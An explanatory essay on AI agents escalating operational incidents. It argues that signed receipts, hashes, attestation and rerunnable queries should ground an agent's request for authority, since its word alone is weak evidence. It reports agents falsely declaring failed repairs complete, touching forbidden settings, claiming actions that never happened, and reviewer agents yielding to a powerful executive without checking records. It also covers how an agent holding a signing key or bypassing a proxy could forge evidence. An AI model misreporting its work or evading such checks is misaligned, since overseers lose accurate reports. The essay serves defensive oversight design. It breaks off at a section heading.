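# Attested evidence in place of asserted knowledge when AI agents escalate an incident

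## How authority moves during an incident, and what an agent can offer to earn it

Companies now let AI agents look for faults in running computer systems and, within limits, repair them. An agent that finds a fault often lacks permission to repair it, so it asks a person or another program, usually justifying the request by claiming to know what is wrong. It could instead offer attested evidence, which is records that others can check for themselves, such as signed outputs from software tools, logged sensor readings and queries that anyone can run again. The case for relying on this evidence draws on research into organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, and on the cryptography of signed records.

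### Agents, incidents and escalation

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a system that produces text) picks a step toward a goal, carries it out through other software, reads the result and picks the next step. Most steps are tool calls, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format and the surrounding program executes it and returns the output as text. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a typical set of tools for work on failing cloud software, which let them query performance metrics, search logs, trace a request from service to service, and run commands that changed the state of the system.

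An incident is a disturbance in a running system that ordinary procedure does not settle and that someone must act on. Agents resolve many incidents but fail to resolve many others. On the 90 simulated failures in SREGym, success rates ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% for diagnosis and from 40.4% to 78.5% for repair, depending on the agent and its model. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave agents narrow permissions and 20 repair tasks on live applications; the best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. Fu and colleagues also cite R2Act, a study in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

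Error rates like these give operators good reason to restrict what an agent may do alone. When an agent reaches the limit of its permissions, it has to escalate, which means passing a problem, or the authority to act on it, to another agent or person. Authority is permission to take or order an action that others will carry out or not block. The decider is the person or program that grants or refuses authority after receiving a claim.

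### Deference to expertise

In many organizations, rank determines who decides. Research that began in the 1980s found a different arrangement in some of the most dangerous workplaces. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that accidents are normal in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack. Researchers at Berkeley noticed that some of these systems performed remarkably well, as the organizational scholar Kathleen Sutcliffe recalled in the PSNet interview *In Conversation With… Kathleen Sutcliffe, MN, PhD* (2017). They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, and gave them the name still used today, high-reliability organizations.

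In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found a much flatter organization aboard US Navy carriers during flight operations than the steep, by-the-book hierarchy they had expected. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority, and the obligation, to suspend flight operations immediately without asking a superior, because events moved too fast for an appeal up the chain of command. Superiors might criticize the decision later, but they did not penalize a sailor for being wrong, and they often congratulated one who was right. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* likewise found that men at the lowest levels of two nuclear-powered carriers could make important decisions.

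Some details of the carrier case limit how far it applies to agents. The sailor had authority only to call a stop, and a needless stop usually wastes only time. Many other people were also watching. As many as a dozen might follow the radio traffic as crews set the cables that catch each landing aircraft, and two separate stations repeated the settings. In about a million settings aboard the USS Enterprise, no reportable error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Rank also still mattered. Rochlin and colleagues thought the stable hierarchy made the informal dealing possible, with direct orders in reserve for the rare impasse.

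The usual name for the practice is deference to expertise. In *Managing the Unexpected*, an article for business readers, Weick and Sutcliffe advise organizations in trouble to shift leadership to the person or team with the most expertise in the problem, rather than decide by rank alone. Their book of the same title adds that experience is a poor stand-in for expertise, since people can repeat the same experience for years and learn little from it.

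The book's main case is a controlled burn that a crew lit at Cerro Grande, New Mexico, in May 2000. The fire was more active than they had planned for, and at three in the morning the burn's leader phoned a regional dispatcher to ask for twenty fresh firefighters by seven. The dispatcher, who was filling in, would not approve the request before a supervisor arrived at seven. The new crew reached the fire at eleven. Two hours later the fire escaped, and it eventually destroyed 235 homes. Weick and Sutcliffe read the refusal as deference to authority where expertise should have counted. That seems right, but the dispatcher had only the caller's word to go on. It is unclear whether the dispatcher knew that a ten-person crew had already left the mountain, and the later investigations repeatedly considered whether the caller had conveyed enough urgency.

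The opposite error may also have occurred at Cerro Grande. Paul Gleason, a firefighter with a legendary reputation, took over the burn on Friday morning. Weick and Sutcliffe raise the remote possibility that others then became less watchful because they assumed Gleason would catch any problems.

This evidence comes from observing a few organizations that researchers picked because they performed well, so it cannot show how much of the performance came from deference. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies looked at subunits, such as flight operations, which were not necessarily typical of the whole organization.

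### Recognizing who knows

Decisions can move to the expert only if people can tell who that is. Bunderson and Barton point out in *Status cues and expertise assessment in groups* that expertise is not visible, so groups judge by what they can see and often defer to members who merely seem expert. Time together appears to help. In *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, Bunderson (2003) studied self-managed production teams at a large technology firm. Task-related cues better predicted whom members took for an expert in decentralized teams with longer tenure, while social category was the better predictor in centralized teams with shorter tenure.

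Psychologists call a group's shared knowledge of who knows what a transactive memory system, a term Daniel Wegner introduced in 1987. According to *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge through AI agents, these systems have not spread beyond small, stable teams because they take too much work to maintain, so the directory goes stale and people quietly stop using it. Aircraft carriers sustain such a system even though almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. The Navy makes up for the crew's short history together by rotating long-serving chief petty officers among similar ships, assigning many officers who have served on other carriers, and training continuously.

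Software agents usually have no such fleet behind them. An agent may have started running minutes before the incident, and the decider may never have dealt with it. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, observe that the step-by-step records of agents' work typically vanish after one use or stay with the agent that produced them. They propose a shared store from which later agents can retrieve these records. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) proposes a memory that includes profiles of what each agent can do and which teams suit which tasks. From such a profile, a decider can learn which agent tends to do well on database problems, but not whether that agent has read the right log for the current incident. Copies of the same model may differ in what they know only because of what each has just read.

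Agents might not use even a perfect directory. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four language models discuss a problem for four rounds and then take a majority vote. In one exercise, the models ranked fifteen items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and only one member had the expert reasoning behind the official ranking. The teams' error was 55.6% higher than the expert's when the instructions didn't identify the expert, and 58.6% higher when they did. Transcripts show non-experts proposing compromises when they should have deferred to the expert.

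Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams have more trouble using expertise than finding it. Their results on question-answering tests are more mixed. Those tests compared each team with an ideal team that always follows a member with the right answer, if it has one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic fields, teams scored 28% without a named expert and 36% with one, against 47.5% for the ideal. On three of the other four tests, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to the ideal. So recognizing the expert matters a good deal, at least for those tasks, though the models date from 2025 or earlier and the gaps may have changed since.

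Human groups make better use of a knowledgeable member when that person can show the others why an answer is right. *Expertise in Group Problem-Solving*, a University of Illinois dissertation, also lists this demonstrability among the conditions for recognizing expertise. An agent without a reputation can still demonstrate what it found if it has evidence beyond its own statement.

### The replica example

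In this invented example, a company keeps its payments in a database on one machine, the primary. A second machine holds a replica, a copy that receives each change shortly after the primary makes it. At 02:14 the primary fails and customers can no longer pay. Agent R, which has access to the replica, reports "the replica is intact" and asks for authority to switch all traffic to it. The on-call engineer who must decide has never worked with R.

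If R is right, payments resume within a minute or so. If the replica lacks some recent payments, the company may charge customers twice or lose track of what they have paid. Once the replica has taken new payments, switching back requires reconciling two conflicting sets of records. A mistaken switch is therefore much harder to undo than a mistaken halt on a flight deck.

R could offer the engineer any of the following:

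- Its word. This is an assertion, an agent's statement that something is so.
- A signed checksum result. A checksum is a short value that a program computes from a body of data, so that it can compare two copies without reading them side by side. The primary stored a checksum of its payments table at 02:00. A checking tool computes the same value for the replica's table as it stood at 02:00, finds that the two match, and signs a report to that effect.
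- A log extract, here the lines in which the replica recorded the changes it received, up to 02:13.
- A query anyone can run. It might count the payments on the replica between midnight and 02:14 and add up their amounts. The engineer can run it without R's help and set the total beside the card processor's figures.

Every item on the list except R's word is or produces an artifact, which is a record that others can inspect and that exists separately from the agent's statement.

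### Hashes, signatures, times and logs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single payment gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it impractical to construct two different tables with the same hash. Simple checksums catch copying errors but not forgery, so the checking tool should use a hash.

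A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. The checking tool uses its private key to compute a signature from the hash of its report, and anyone with the public key can verify that signature. If R later changed "mismatch" to "match", verification would fail. The signature thus protects the report's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it since the tool signed it.

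Verification shows only that someone with access to the private key signed, so the signature's value as evidence depends on who holds the key. If R can use the key, R can sign any result at all, and the signature is no better evidence than R's word. R cannot forge a report if the key is held by a separate service that signs only its own results, though R can still choose whether to pass the report along. A receipt is a signed record that a particular tool call took place and of what it returned. Attestation is the broader term for any signed statement by a device, program or service about what it observed or what state it was in.

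The signature covers the timestamp in the record, so R cannot change a report's time from 02:00 to 02:20, but the timestamp is only as accurate as the clock that supplied it. A separate time-stamping service can reduce dependence on that clock by signing the report's hash together with the time from its own clock.

The engineer sends a nonce, a fresh random number that serves as a challenge, and the checking tool includes it in the report before signing. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the tool must have signed the report after the engineer sent it. This prevents a replay, which means presenting a genuine old record, such as last night's report, as if it were current. The Stuxnet malware used a replay to hide its sabotage of an enrichment plant.

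An append-only log accepts new entries and exposes any change to old ones. In a common design, each hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash: *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *e*ₙ is the new entry and *H* the hash function. If someone deletes the replica's entry for 02:09, the later hashes no longer match the remaining entries. The engineer can rely on this check only if another party has kept a copy of a recent hash, because otherwise whoever controls the whole log could recompute every hash after the deletion.

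## Why an agent's word is weak ground for authority

An agent such as R can give its word within seconds, and what it reports may well be true. The case for not acting on its word runs as follows:

1. During an incident, authority should go to whoever knows what is wrong.
2. The decider cannot observe knowledge, only signals of it.
3. An assertion costs an agent the same whether it is true or false.
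4. A good artifact is hard to produce when the claim it supports is false.
5. Authority should therefore rest on artifacts.

Most of the objections concern what an agent must do or risk to make an assertion. The conclusion is also a little too strong, because a fairly accurate agent's claim still carries some information even without evidence.

### Authority should go to whoever knows

The research on aircraft carriers supports this idea for people, but agents complicate it because they can repair a system without knowing what was wrong with it. In the simulated failures that Clark and colleagues used, agents with a correct diagnosis repaired the system 68% to 89% of the time, but agents with a wrong diagnosis still repaired it 22% to 62% of the time. Some of these agents matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy, and others tried something else when the failure persisted.

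Trial and error is fine when a failed attempt does little harm, as with restarting a service that stores no data. Knowledge matters most for actions like switching payments to a damaged replica, which the engineer may not be able to undo cleanly.

### The decider sees only signals of knowledge

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. The on-call engineer may know databases well but still be a novice about the state of this replica at 02:14.

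Goldman doubted that novices can often judge an expert's argument directly, because they cannot tell whether its premises are true. They can watch who handles objections better, but a quick, smooth answer may only reflect practice in debate. That warning applies more strongly to language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right. Goldman found track records more promising, because a claim that a novice cannot assess today may become easy to check later. For example, people who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still check the prediction by looking up on the day. The query on the replica gives the engineer a similar check within seconds, without having to follow R's reasoning.

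Without such a check, deciders fall back on cues like rank and confidence. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, had pairs of agents discuss which of two texts was better, and varied only one agent's role name. Names that suggested expertise, such as "Specialist", generally swayed the other agent more than names that suggested formal rank, such as "Judge". The study used older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on a task with no right answer, so it can't show whether this influence leads to errors. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that it did in a simulated team, where agents dropped plans that complied with the applicable standards and adopted another agent's position once that agent appeared to have authority.

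An agent's rating of its own ability is another weak cue. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Microsoft and LMU Munich, tested ten models on simulated office work. In one task, a coordinating agent had to send a software contract worth $180,000 a year to one of three reviewers: a legal agent, a commercial agent or a generalist. The contract's most important defect was a clause that allowed subcontractors to process data in any country. The clause looked ordinary, and only the legal agent could search the company policy that it violated. The coordinator chose among the reviewers based on their own reports of their ability and speed.

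It passed over the legal agent in 149 of 240 runs (62.1%). The legal agent caught the clause in 84.1% of the reviews it received. The generalist received 57.1% of the contracts and caught the clause in 35.4% of them.

Ma and colleagues also measured each reviewer's skill by having it review the contract alone. They converted self-ratings of low, medium and high to 0.33, 0.66 and 1.00, then subtracted the measured score. The commercial agent overrated itself by 0.148 on average. The generalist's average gap was almost zero (−0.001), yet most of the misrouted contracts went to it. Even an accurate self-rating was a poor guide here, because the coordinator could not tell from it who could read the policy.

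The setup did make this mistake more likely. Its designers instructed the legal agent to hedge and to quote a turnaround of several days, while the coordinator faced a 12-hour deadline. In the standard version, the coordinator misrouted 23 of 30 contracts. Relaxing its deadline cut the misrouting rate by 56.7 percentage points, and giving it a written registry of the reviewers' verified abilities cut the rate by 23.3 points. Real incidents also involve time pressure, so the problem probably carries over to them, though the 62.1% figure may not.

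### An assertion costs the same whether it is true or false

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model, in which a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more the sender can convey. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects incorrect statements in the original proof, but the theorem stands.

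A simple case shows why the message has to be vague. Let *θ* be the amount of authority that an incident warrants, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The decider wants to grant exactly *θ*. The agent's objective favors a little more, *θ* + *b*, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred grant. Exact reports cannot work, because if the decider believed the agent's number, the agent would do best by reporting *θ* + *b*. The decider would learn to subtract *b*, and the agent would then add more.

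Two vague messages can work. Suppose the agent reports "minor" when *θ* is below some cutoff *x*, and "serious" when it is above. The decider responds with the average of each range, which is *x*/2 for "minor" and (1 + *x*)/2 for "serious". An agent exactly at the cutoff must have no reason to prefer either message, so its preferred grant has to lie halfway between the two responses:

*x* + *b* = (1 + 2*x*)/4, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

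With *b* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, the decider grants either 0.15 or 0.65, and no arrangement with three or more messages works. When *b* reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and the agent can convey nothing.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk*, talk can reveal everything when the two sides share the same interests, and it is worthless when their interests are directly opposed. It is also worthless if the sender always wants the same action. If R's objective always favored receiving authority, the engineer would learn nothing from R's request.

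Few companies would build such an agent on purpose, although one rewarded for closing incidents quickly might come close. An agent that mostly shares the company's goals can convey a lot by talking. There are also at least three reasons to think that making a false assertion has some downside for the agent.

**Reputation.** A speaker who deals with the same people again can lose their trust by making a false claim. R may have started running only minutes ago, but the company could keep a common record for all agents with the same model and setup. That record would help with familiar problems but could mislead on new ones. When Clark and colleagues tested the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4 and no distracting faults, it correctly diagnosed 76.5% of the failures taken from older benchmarks but only 25.6% of the new kinds of failure. The lower figure may be more relevant, because an incident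 is by definition something that ordinary procedure does not settle.

Developers can train a model not to assert what it has reason to think false, which works somewhat like a cost of lying. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. Good honesty training would move R away from cheap talk, and this is a fair objection as far as deliberate falsehood goes. But the engineer would still need reason to believe that the training worked and holds up under the pressure of an incident. Honesty also doesn't correct R's sincere mistakes.

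The philosopher Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker who openly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. He accepts that other conditions determine whether the reason is a good one. Putriningrum argues in *The Importance of Sincerity* that the speaker's assurance is weak support by itself, even if Moran is right about what it is.

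R's assurance seems weaker still. People who answer for a claim can be asked to justify it and may suffer if they cannot, but R may no longer be running when someone discovers the missing payments. The company that operates R can accept responsibility in its place, and customers routinely rely on vendors this way. However, the company's promise covers R's work in general, so the engineer cannot use it to tell whether R read the right log tonight.

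A speaker is also responsible for what they actually claimed, and agents often change the claim when they pass a message on. In another of Ma and colleagues' tasks, a finance manager personally leaned toward giving a customer an 18% discount, which a committee had not yet approved. The first agent to summarize the discussion dropped the manager's hedge in 137 of 146 summaries. After several more handoffs, 38 of 150 runs ended with an email that misstated whether the discount had approval or whether anyone had requested it. If R's message reaches the engineer through other agents, the engineer may receive an assurance that R never gave.

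### Agents are often wrong without any intent to mislead

Honest error is probably the more common problem during incidents. Even the best combination of agent and model that Clark and colleagues tested gave a wrong diagnosis more than a quarter of the time. When they added brief, unrelated disturbances to the system, diagnostic success fell by 2.3 to 10.7 percentage points across all combinations. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it did not fit the anomaly they were pursuing.

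Disk errors gave the agents even more trouble. All of them blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed checking the disk. An agent could sincerely report such a diagnosis and still send the engineer to the wrong part of the system.

Incident-Arena, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, uses newer models and grades repairs instead of diagnoses. Agents failed 1,948 of its 3,000 trials. They ran out of time or steps in 325 trials and declared the job finished in the rest. By these counts, about six in ten declarations followed a repair that failed the benchmark's checks. Some of those repairs failed because the agent had changed a setting it was not supposed to touch, so not every declaration was false in the ordinary sense.

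In 595 trials on tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the reference solution. They declared the repair complete in 549 of these trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Across all tasks, the agent declared success in 756 of the 1,948 failures while the service was still performing outside its normal limits. An engineer could have caught many of these errors by looking at the service's current performance.

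A correct answer may also lack good grounds. Fu and colleagues cite Cloud-OpsBench, a benchmark on which agents reached a root-cause accuracy of 0.76 but an evidence-closure rate of only 0.38. They take this as a sign that diagnoses are often ungrounded. A decider who sees only the stated cause cannot tell whether the diagnosis is well supported or a lucky guess.

### A good artifact is hard to produce when the claim is false

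Bayes' rule gives a way to compare R's word with a checksum. Let *p* be the probability that the replica is intact before the engineer receives any evidence. Let *t* be the probability of receiving a certain piece of evidence if the replica is intact, and *f* the probability of receiving the same evidence if it is not. After receiving the evidence, the engineer should believe that the replica is intact with probability

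*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose *p*, the prior probability that the replica is intact, is 0.70. Suppose R reports "the replica is intact" in 95% of the cases where this is true and 40% of the cases where it is false, perhaps because R sometimes reads the wrong log. R's claim then raises the probability to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.120), or about 0.85.

Now suppose the engineer has a checksum match and has not heard from R. An intact replica produces a match 99% of the time, and a damaged one 2% of the time. The probability that the replica is intact becomes 0.693 / (0.693 + 0.006), or 0.99.

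| Evidence | If intact (*t*) | If not intact (*f*) | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.70 |
| R's claim | 95% | 40% | 0.85 |
| Checksum match | 99% | 2% | 0.99 |

The chance of switching to a damaged replica is therefore about 15% if the engineer acts on R's word and under 1% if the engineer acts on the checksum. Whether either risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The engineer should not combine the two updates as if they were independent, since R may have based its claim on the same checksum.

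Almost all of the difference comes from *f*. R's claim is about as likely as a checksum match when the replica is intact, but twenty times as likely when it is not. If R reported "intact" 95% of the time regardless of the truth, its claim would be uninformative cheap talk and would leave the probability at 0.70.

The invented 2% also rests on an assumption about which payments a damaged replica is missing. The checksum covers the payments table as it stood at 02:00, and the primary failed at 02:14. If half of all damaged replicas are missing only payments from those fourteen minutes, about half of them will still match at 02:00. A match then gives a probability of only 0.82, slightly lower than R's word gives. So a signature alone does not make an artifact good evidence for a claim. The artifact must also be unlikely to appear when that particular claim is false. Forgery is one way it could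 appear anyway, so a receipt is stronger evidence when R has no access to the signing key.

### How deciders treat a bare claim

Ma and colleagues tested what happens when a decider receives a false claim and can check it. Each of their 480 runs used the same invented incident, a 47-minute outage of a payments system. The company had caused it by installing an update that cut the database connection limit from 200 to 20, but a reporting agent blamed an outside vendor.

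A second agent, the reviewer, had to give an official cause for the incident. It could choose to consult a deployment log, an error log, the vendor's status page, an extract from the service contract and a runbook (a guide to handling incidents), but none of these were shown to it automatically. The error log showed that the company's own connection errors began about two minutes before the first error on the vendor's side. Opening a restricted record took 20 minutes of simulated time, against a 30-minute target for closing the incident, and the reviewer could read at most two records.

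The researchers varied who made the claim but kept the false conclusion the same. The reporter was a vice president with power over the reviewer's staffing and performance rating, a senior lawyer, an engineering intern, or an unlabeled agent. Ten models each played the reviewer in four jobs, with three runs per combination, for 120 runs per kind of reporter.

| Reporter | Reviewer opened a relevant record | Reviewer publicly blamed the vendor |
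|---|---|---|
| Vice president with power | 94 of 120 | 20.0% |
| Senior lawyer | 111 of 120 | 6.7% |
| Intern | 117 of 120 | 1.7% |
| No label | 116 of 120 | 4.2% |

The reviewers were more likely to accept the same unsupported claim, and less likely to check it, when it came from the vice president. The public report contradicted the reviewer's private conclusion in only 3 of the 480 runs, so the vice president's power seems to have worked mainly by discouraging investigation. Reviewers who received the claim from the vice president closed the incident in 35.9 minutes on average, compared with 43.1 to 44.3 minutes for the others, which made the process look efficient.

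The reviewer blamed the vendor in 0.46% of the 438 runs in which it opened a relevant record and in 88.1% of the 42 runs in which it opened none. This comparison is hard to interpret because the models chose whether to open a record. Models that chose to look may have been more careful in other ways, and four of the ten never blamed the vendor even when the vice president blamed it. The comparison between reporters is sounder because the researchers chose which reporter each reviewer faced.

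Even reviewers who opened a record reached a wrong private conclusion 18.5% of the time, and those wrong conclusions usually did not blame the vendor.

A smaller experiment with 48 runs tried to separate the effect of the vice president's title from that of the power that came with it. Power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the title lowered it by 8.3 points. With only 12 runs per condition, the effect of power could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). If it is real, an organization cannot solve the problem just by hiding job titles from its agents.

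### Requiring evidence before the decision

Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that the agent writing the report could not enter an official cause without submitting the records behind it. A separate checking agent, which did not see the original reporter's claim, tested whether the records supported the cause. It considered the order of events, the mechanism, the effect of undoing the change, and whether the records ruled out other causes. The system rejected records that were out of date or came from another incident, and the writing agent could not approve its own report.

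In 20 new runs, no report blamed the vendor, and all 20 reports were complete. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the check made the difference. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 16.1%. All 20 runs used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two closely related models had never blamed the vendor in the original experiment, even without the check. Only eight runs involved the powerful vice president.

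Requiring evidence can also change what agents submit. In a separate test, an auditing agent read records of completed work and reported what had gone wrong. When it had to quote specific steps in a fixed format, 80 of its 81 findings cited steps that exist in the record. When the same model could write freely, only 42 of 87 did. A cited step may still fail to support the finding, but a reader can look it up.

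Requiring evidence can also cause problems. An earlier version of the check on outage reports blocked a well-supported cause, so the agent could not finish its report.

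## What a signed record establishes

A matching checksum is stronger evidence than R's word only if R could not have written the report itself. The strength of a signed record as evidence therefore depends on who signed it and what the signer could observe.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a vocabulary for this problem. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *RFC 9334*, describe how one computer can learn whether another is in a good state before trusting it. The document is informational and not a formal standard. It defines three main roles:

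- The attester produces evidence about itself, such as signed measurements of the software it is running.
- The verifier checks that evidence against a policy and issues a signed result. The policy often includes reference values, which are the measurements that a healthy system should give.
- The relying party uses the result to decide whether to grant access or carry out a request.

The on-call engineer is the relying party. The checking tool acts as the verifier when it compares the replica's checksum with the reference value, which is the checksum the primary stored at 02:00. R and the replica are on the attester's side, because R is requesting the authority and the replica's condition is in doubt.

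An attester consists of a target environment, which is examined, and an attesting environment, which takes the measurements and signs them. Birkholz and colleagues assume the two are isolated enough that the target environment cannot forge evidence about itself. R therefore belongs with the target. It can request a measurement and deliver the result, but something R cannot alter must read the table and hold the key. Here the checking tool also does this, since one program may play several roles.

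The result can reach the engineer in two ways. In the passport model, R obtains the verifier's signed result and presents it to the engineer. In the background-check model, R gives its evidence to the engineer, who sends it to the verifier. The passport model still works if the outage has cut the engineer off from the verifier, though the result may be out of date.

Either way, the engineer has to start by trusting something, usually a public key they already accept as the verifier's, called a trust anchor. The verifier relies on a manufacturer or another party to vouch for the attesting environment. The chain of trust ends at a root of trust, a component that nothing else measures.

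Birkholz and colleagues mainly address the state of whole devices, such as whether a laptop is running approved software. During an incident, whoever makes the decision more often needs to know what a tool returned on a particular occasion, which calls for a receipt.

### Inside a tool receipt

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that creates a receipt for every tool call. The runtime, the program that runs tools for the model, signs each receipt with a key the model cannot read. In one example, a user asks for messages from Alice, and an email search finds three.

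| Field | Content in the example | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code | Find the receipt that the model cites, or discover that none exists |
| Tool name | Email search | Confirm which tool ran |
| Input hash | Hash of the search terms | Confirm that the call used particular search terms |
| Output hash | Hash of the raw results | Confirm that a copy of the results is unaltered |
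| Result count | 3 | Compare it with the number in the model's answer |
| Facts | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | Compare them with names and other details in the answer |
| Timestamp | Time in milliseconds | See when the call took place by the runtime's clock |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | See how long the call took |
| Signature | A keyed hash of five other fields | Confirm that someone with the key made the receipt |

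The process runs as follows:

1. The runtime performs the search, then creates and stores the receipt.
2. The model receives the raw results and the receipt's identifier.
3. The model writes its answer. It tags each factual claim with the receipt it relies on and the kind of claim it is, such as direct tool output, an inference, or a statement that nothing was found.
4. A checking program looks up each receipt, verifies the signature, and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts. If the model claims that nothing was found, the count must be zero.
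5. The user receives the answer with a trust rating.

Basu describes the result count as protected, but the signing formula covers only the identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the timestamp. Someone with access to the stored receipt could change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. A checker could catch this by recounting the raw results if someone had kept them, but signing every field would be simpler.

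NabaOS also uses an HMAC, a keyed hash that creates and checks signatures with the same secret key. This is fine within one runtime. But to check a receipt personally, the engineer would need that key, which can also forge receipts, and so could not use the receipt to prove anything to a third party. A receipt meant for outsiders needs a public-key signature, like the one on the checking tool's report.

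### How many false reports receipts catch

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained a planted error, 200 for each of six types. NabaOS detected 94.2% of fabricated tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It did less well on inferences presented as direct observations (82.3%) and on web sources that the model had never opened (78.4%).

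NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses. It added about 12 milliseconds per response in the main test, and Basu gives an upper limit of 15 milliseconds. The best alternative, a classifier based on features of the response text, caught 68% of the errors and flagged 10% of the clean responses.

The detection rates are best treated as approximate. The six types were equally common, so the overall rate should be their average, about 87%, but Basu reports 91%. None of the six rates is a multiple of half a percentage point, as each would be after a single pass over 200 cases. It is also odd that any fabricated call escaped detection, since looking up a nonexistent receipt should always fail. Agents' own mistakes may also be subtler than planted ones.

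Of the claims that NabaOS rated "fully verified", 98.7% were correct. Most of the rest were wrong because the tool itself had returned wrong data. Receipts can show that R misreported a tool's output, but not that the output was right.

### Who holds the signing key

A signature made with R's own key protects against impostors but not against R's errors. Suppose, in the replica example, that R held the checking tool's key and signed a false match whenever it would have made a false claim, which it did for 40% of damaged replicas. The engineer would then see a match for about 41% of damaged replicas (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.40) instead of 2%. A match would raise the probability that the replica is intact only to 0.85, the same as R's unsigned claim did.

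**The runtime.** Giving the signing key to the runtime, as NabaOS does, protects against the model's mistakes and fabrications. However, the operator (the company or team that runs the agent) usually controls the runtime too. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out that NabaOS receipts therefore don't protect against a compromised operator. That may be acceptable in the replica example, since R's operator and the engineer work for the same company and the main danger is an honest error by R. It would be less acceptable if R belonged to an outside vendor whose own mistake might have caused the outage.

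All of the agent's tool calls can instead pass through a proxy, a separate program that signs the receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a proxy that keeps the signing key in its own process and removes it from the settings it passes to the tools. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the proxy, for example through direct access to a command line.

The proxy records whether a call succeeded, ran but failed, was invalid and never ran, or ended in a crash. During an incident, R might report that it had "run the integrity check" when the tool had rejected the request as invalid, and the record would show that the check never ran. In Maxwell's tests, the proxy classified all 40 calls correctly, and the verification software rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered.

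Matching an agent's prose to the receipts was much harder. In 60 live exchanges, 26 messages claimed actions that the records did not support, and Epistemic Guard caught 25 of them. It also flagged 13 of the 34 accurate messages, a false-alarm rate of 38%. Seven false alarms came from sentences reporting that the agent had tried something and failed. The other six involved tool names that the software did not recognize.

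The receipts still helped. Without them, the same software flagged 71% of the accurate messages. On a separate set of 250 cases, the false-alarm rate with receipts was about 10%. Maxwell accepts some false alarms because the agent only has to rewrite its message. False alarms could do more harm during an outage, since an engineer who often sees accurate reports flagged may start to ignore the flags.

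R could avoid some of these errors by making claims in a fixed format. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol with four types of claim, including the claim that a person approved something. Each claim comes with records from a log that the agent cannot write to, and a program rates the claim as proven, unproven or failed. The log also contains results that agents report about their own work, but a claim that rests only on such a report never counts as proven, because a self-report does not become independent evidence when another party stores and signs it.

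Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of them false. It rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. All 10 relied on outdated evidence, such as a test that passed before someone changed the code. Models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and all 712 of the false messages. The comparison somewhat favors Ghosh's design, because the other protocols mostly exist to establish who sent a message or authorized a purchase, and because Ghosh wrote both the new protocol and the benchmark.

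A proxy often belongs to the operator too. In Sello, Figuera's system, the service that the agent calls signs the receipt. The service carries out or refuses the request, then records the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts this record so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and adds it to a public append-only log. An attacker who controlled both R and its operator still could not forge the receipt.

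In the replica example, the card processor could sign its answer to a query about the night's payments. The processor handled those payments itself and has no stake in whether R receives authority. It cannot attest to what the replica contains, though, because it cannot see inside the company's database. An outside signer is more independent than the operator but often sees less.

Services would also have to agree to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and sees little reason for services to start. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds, so processing time is not the obstacle.

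### If the operator and the service collude

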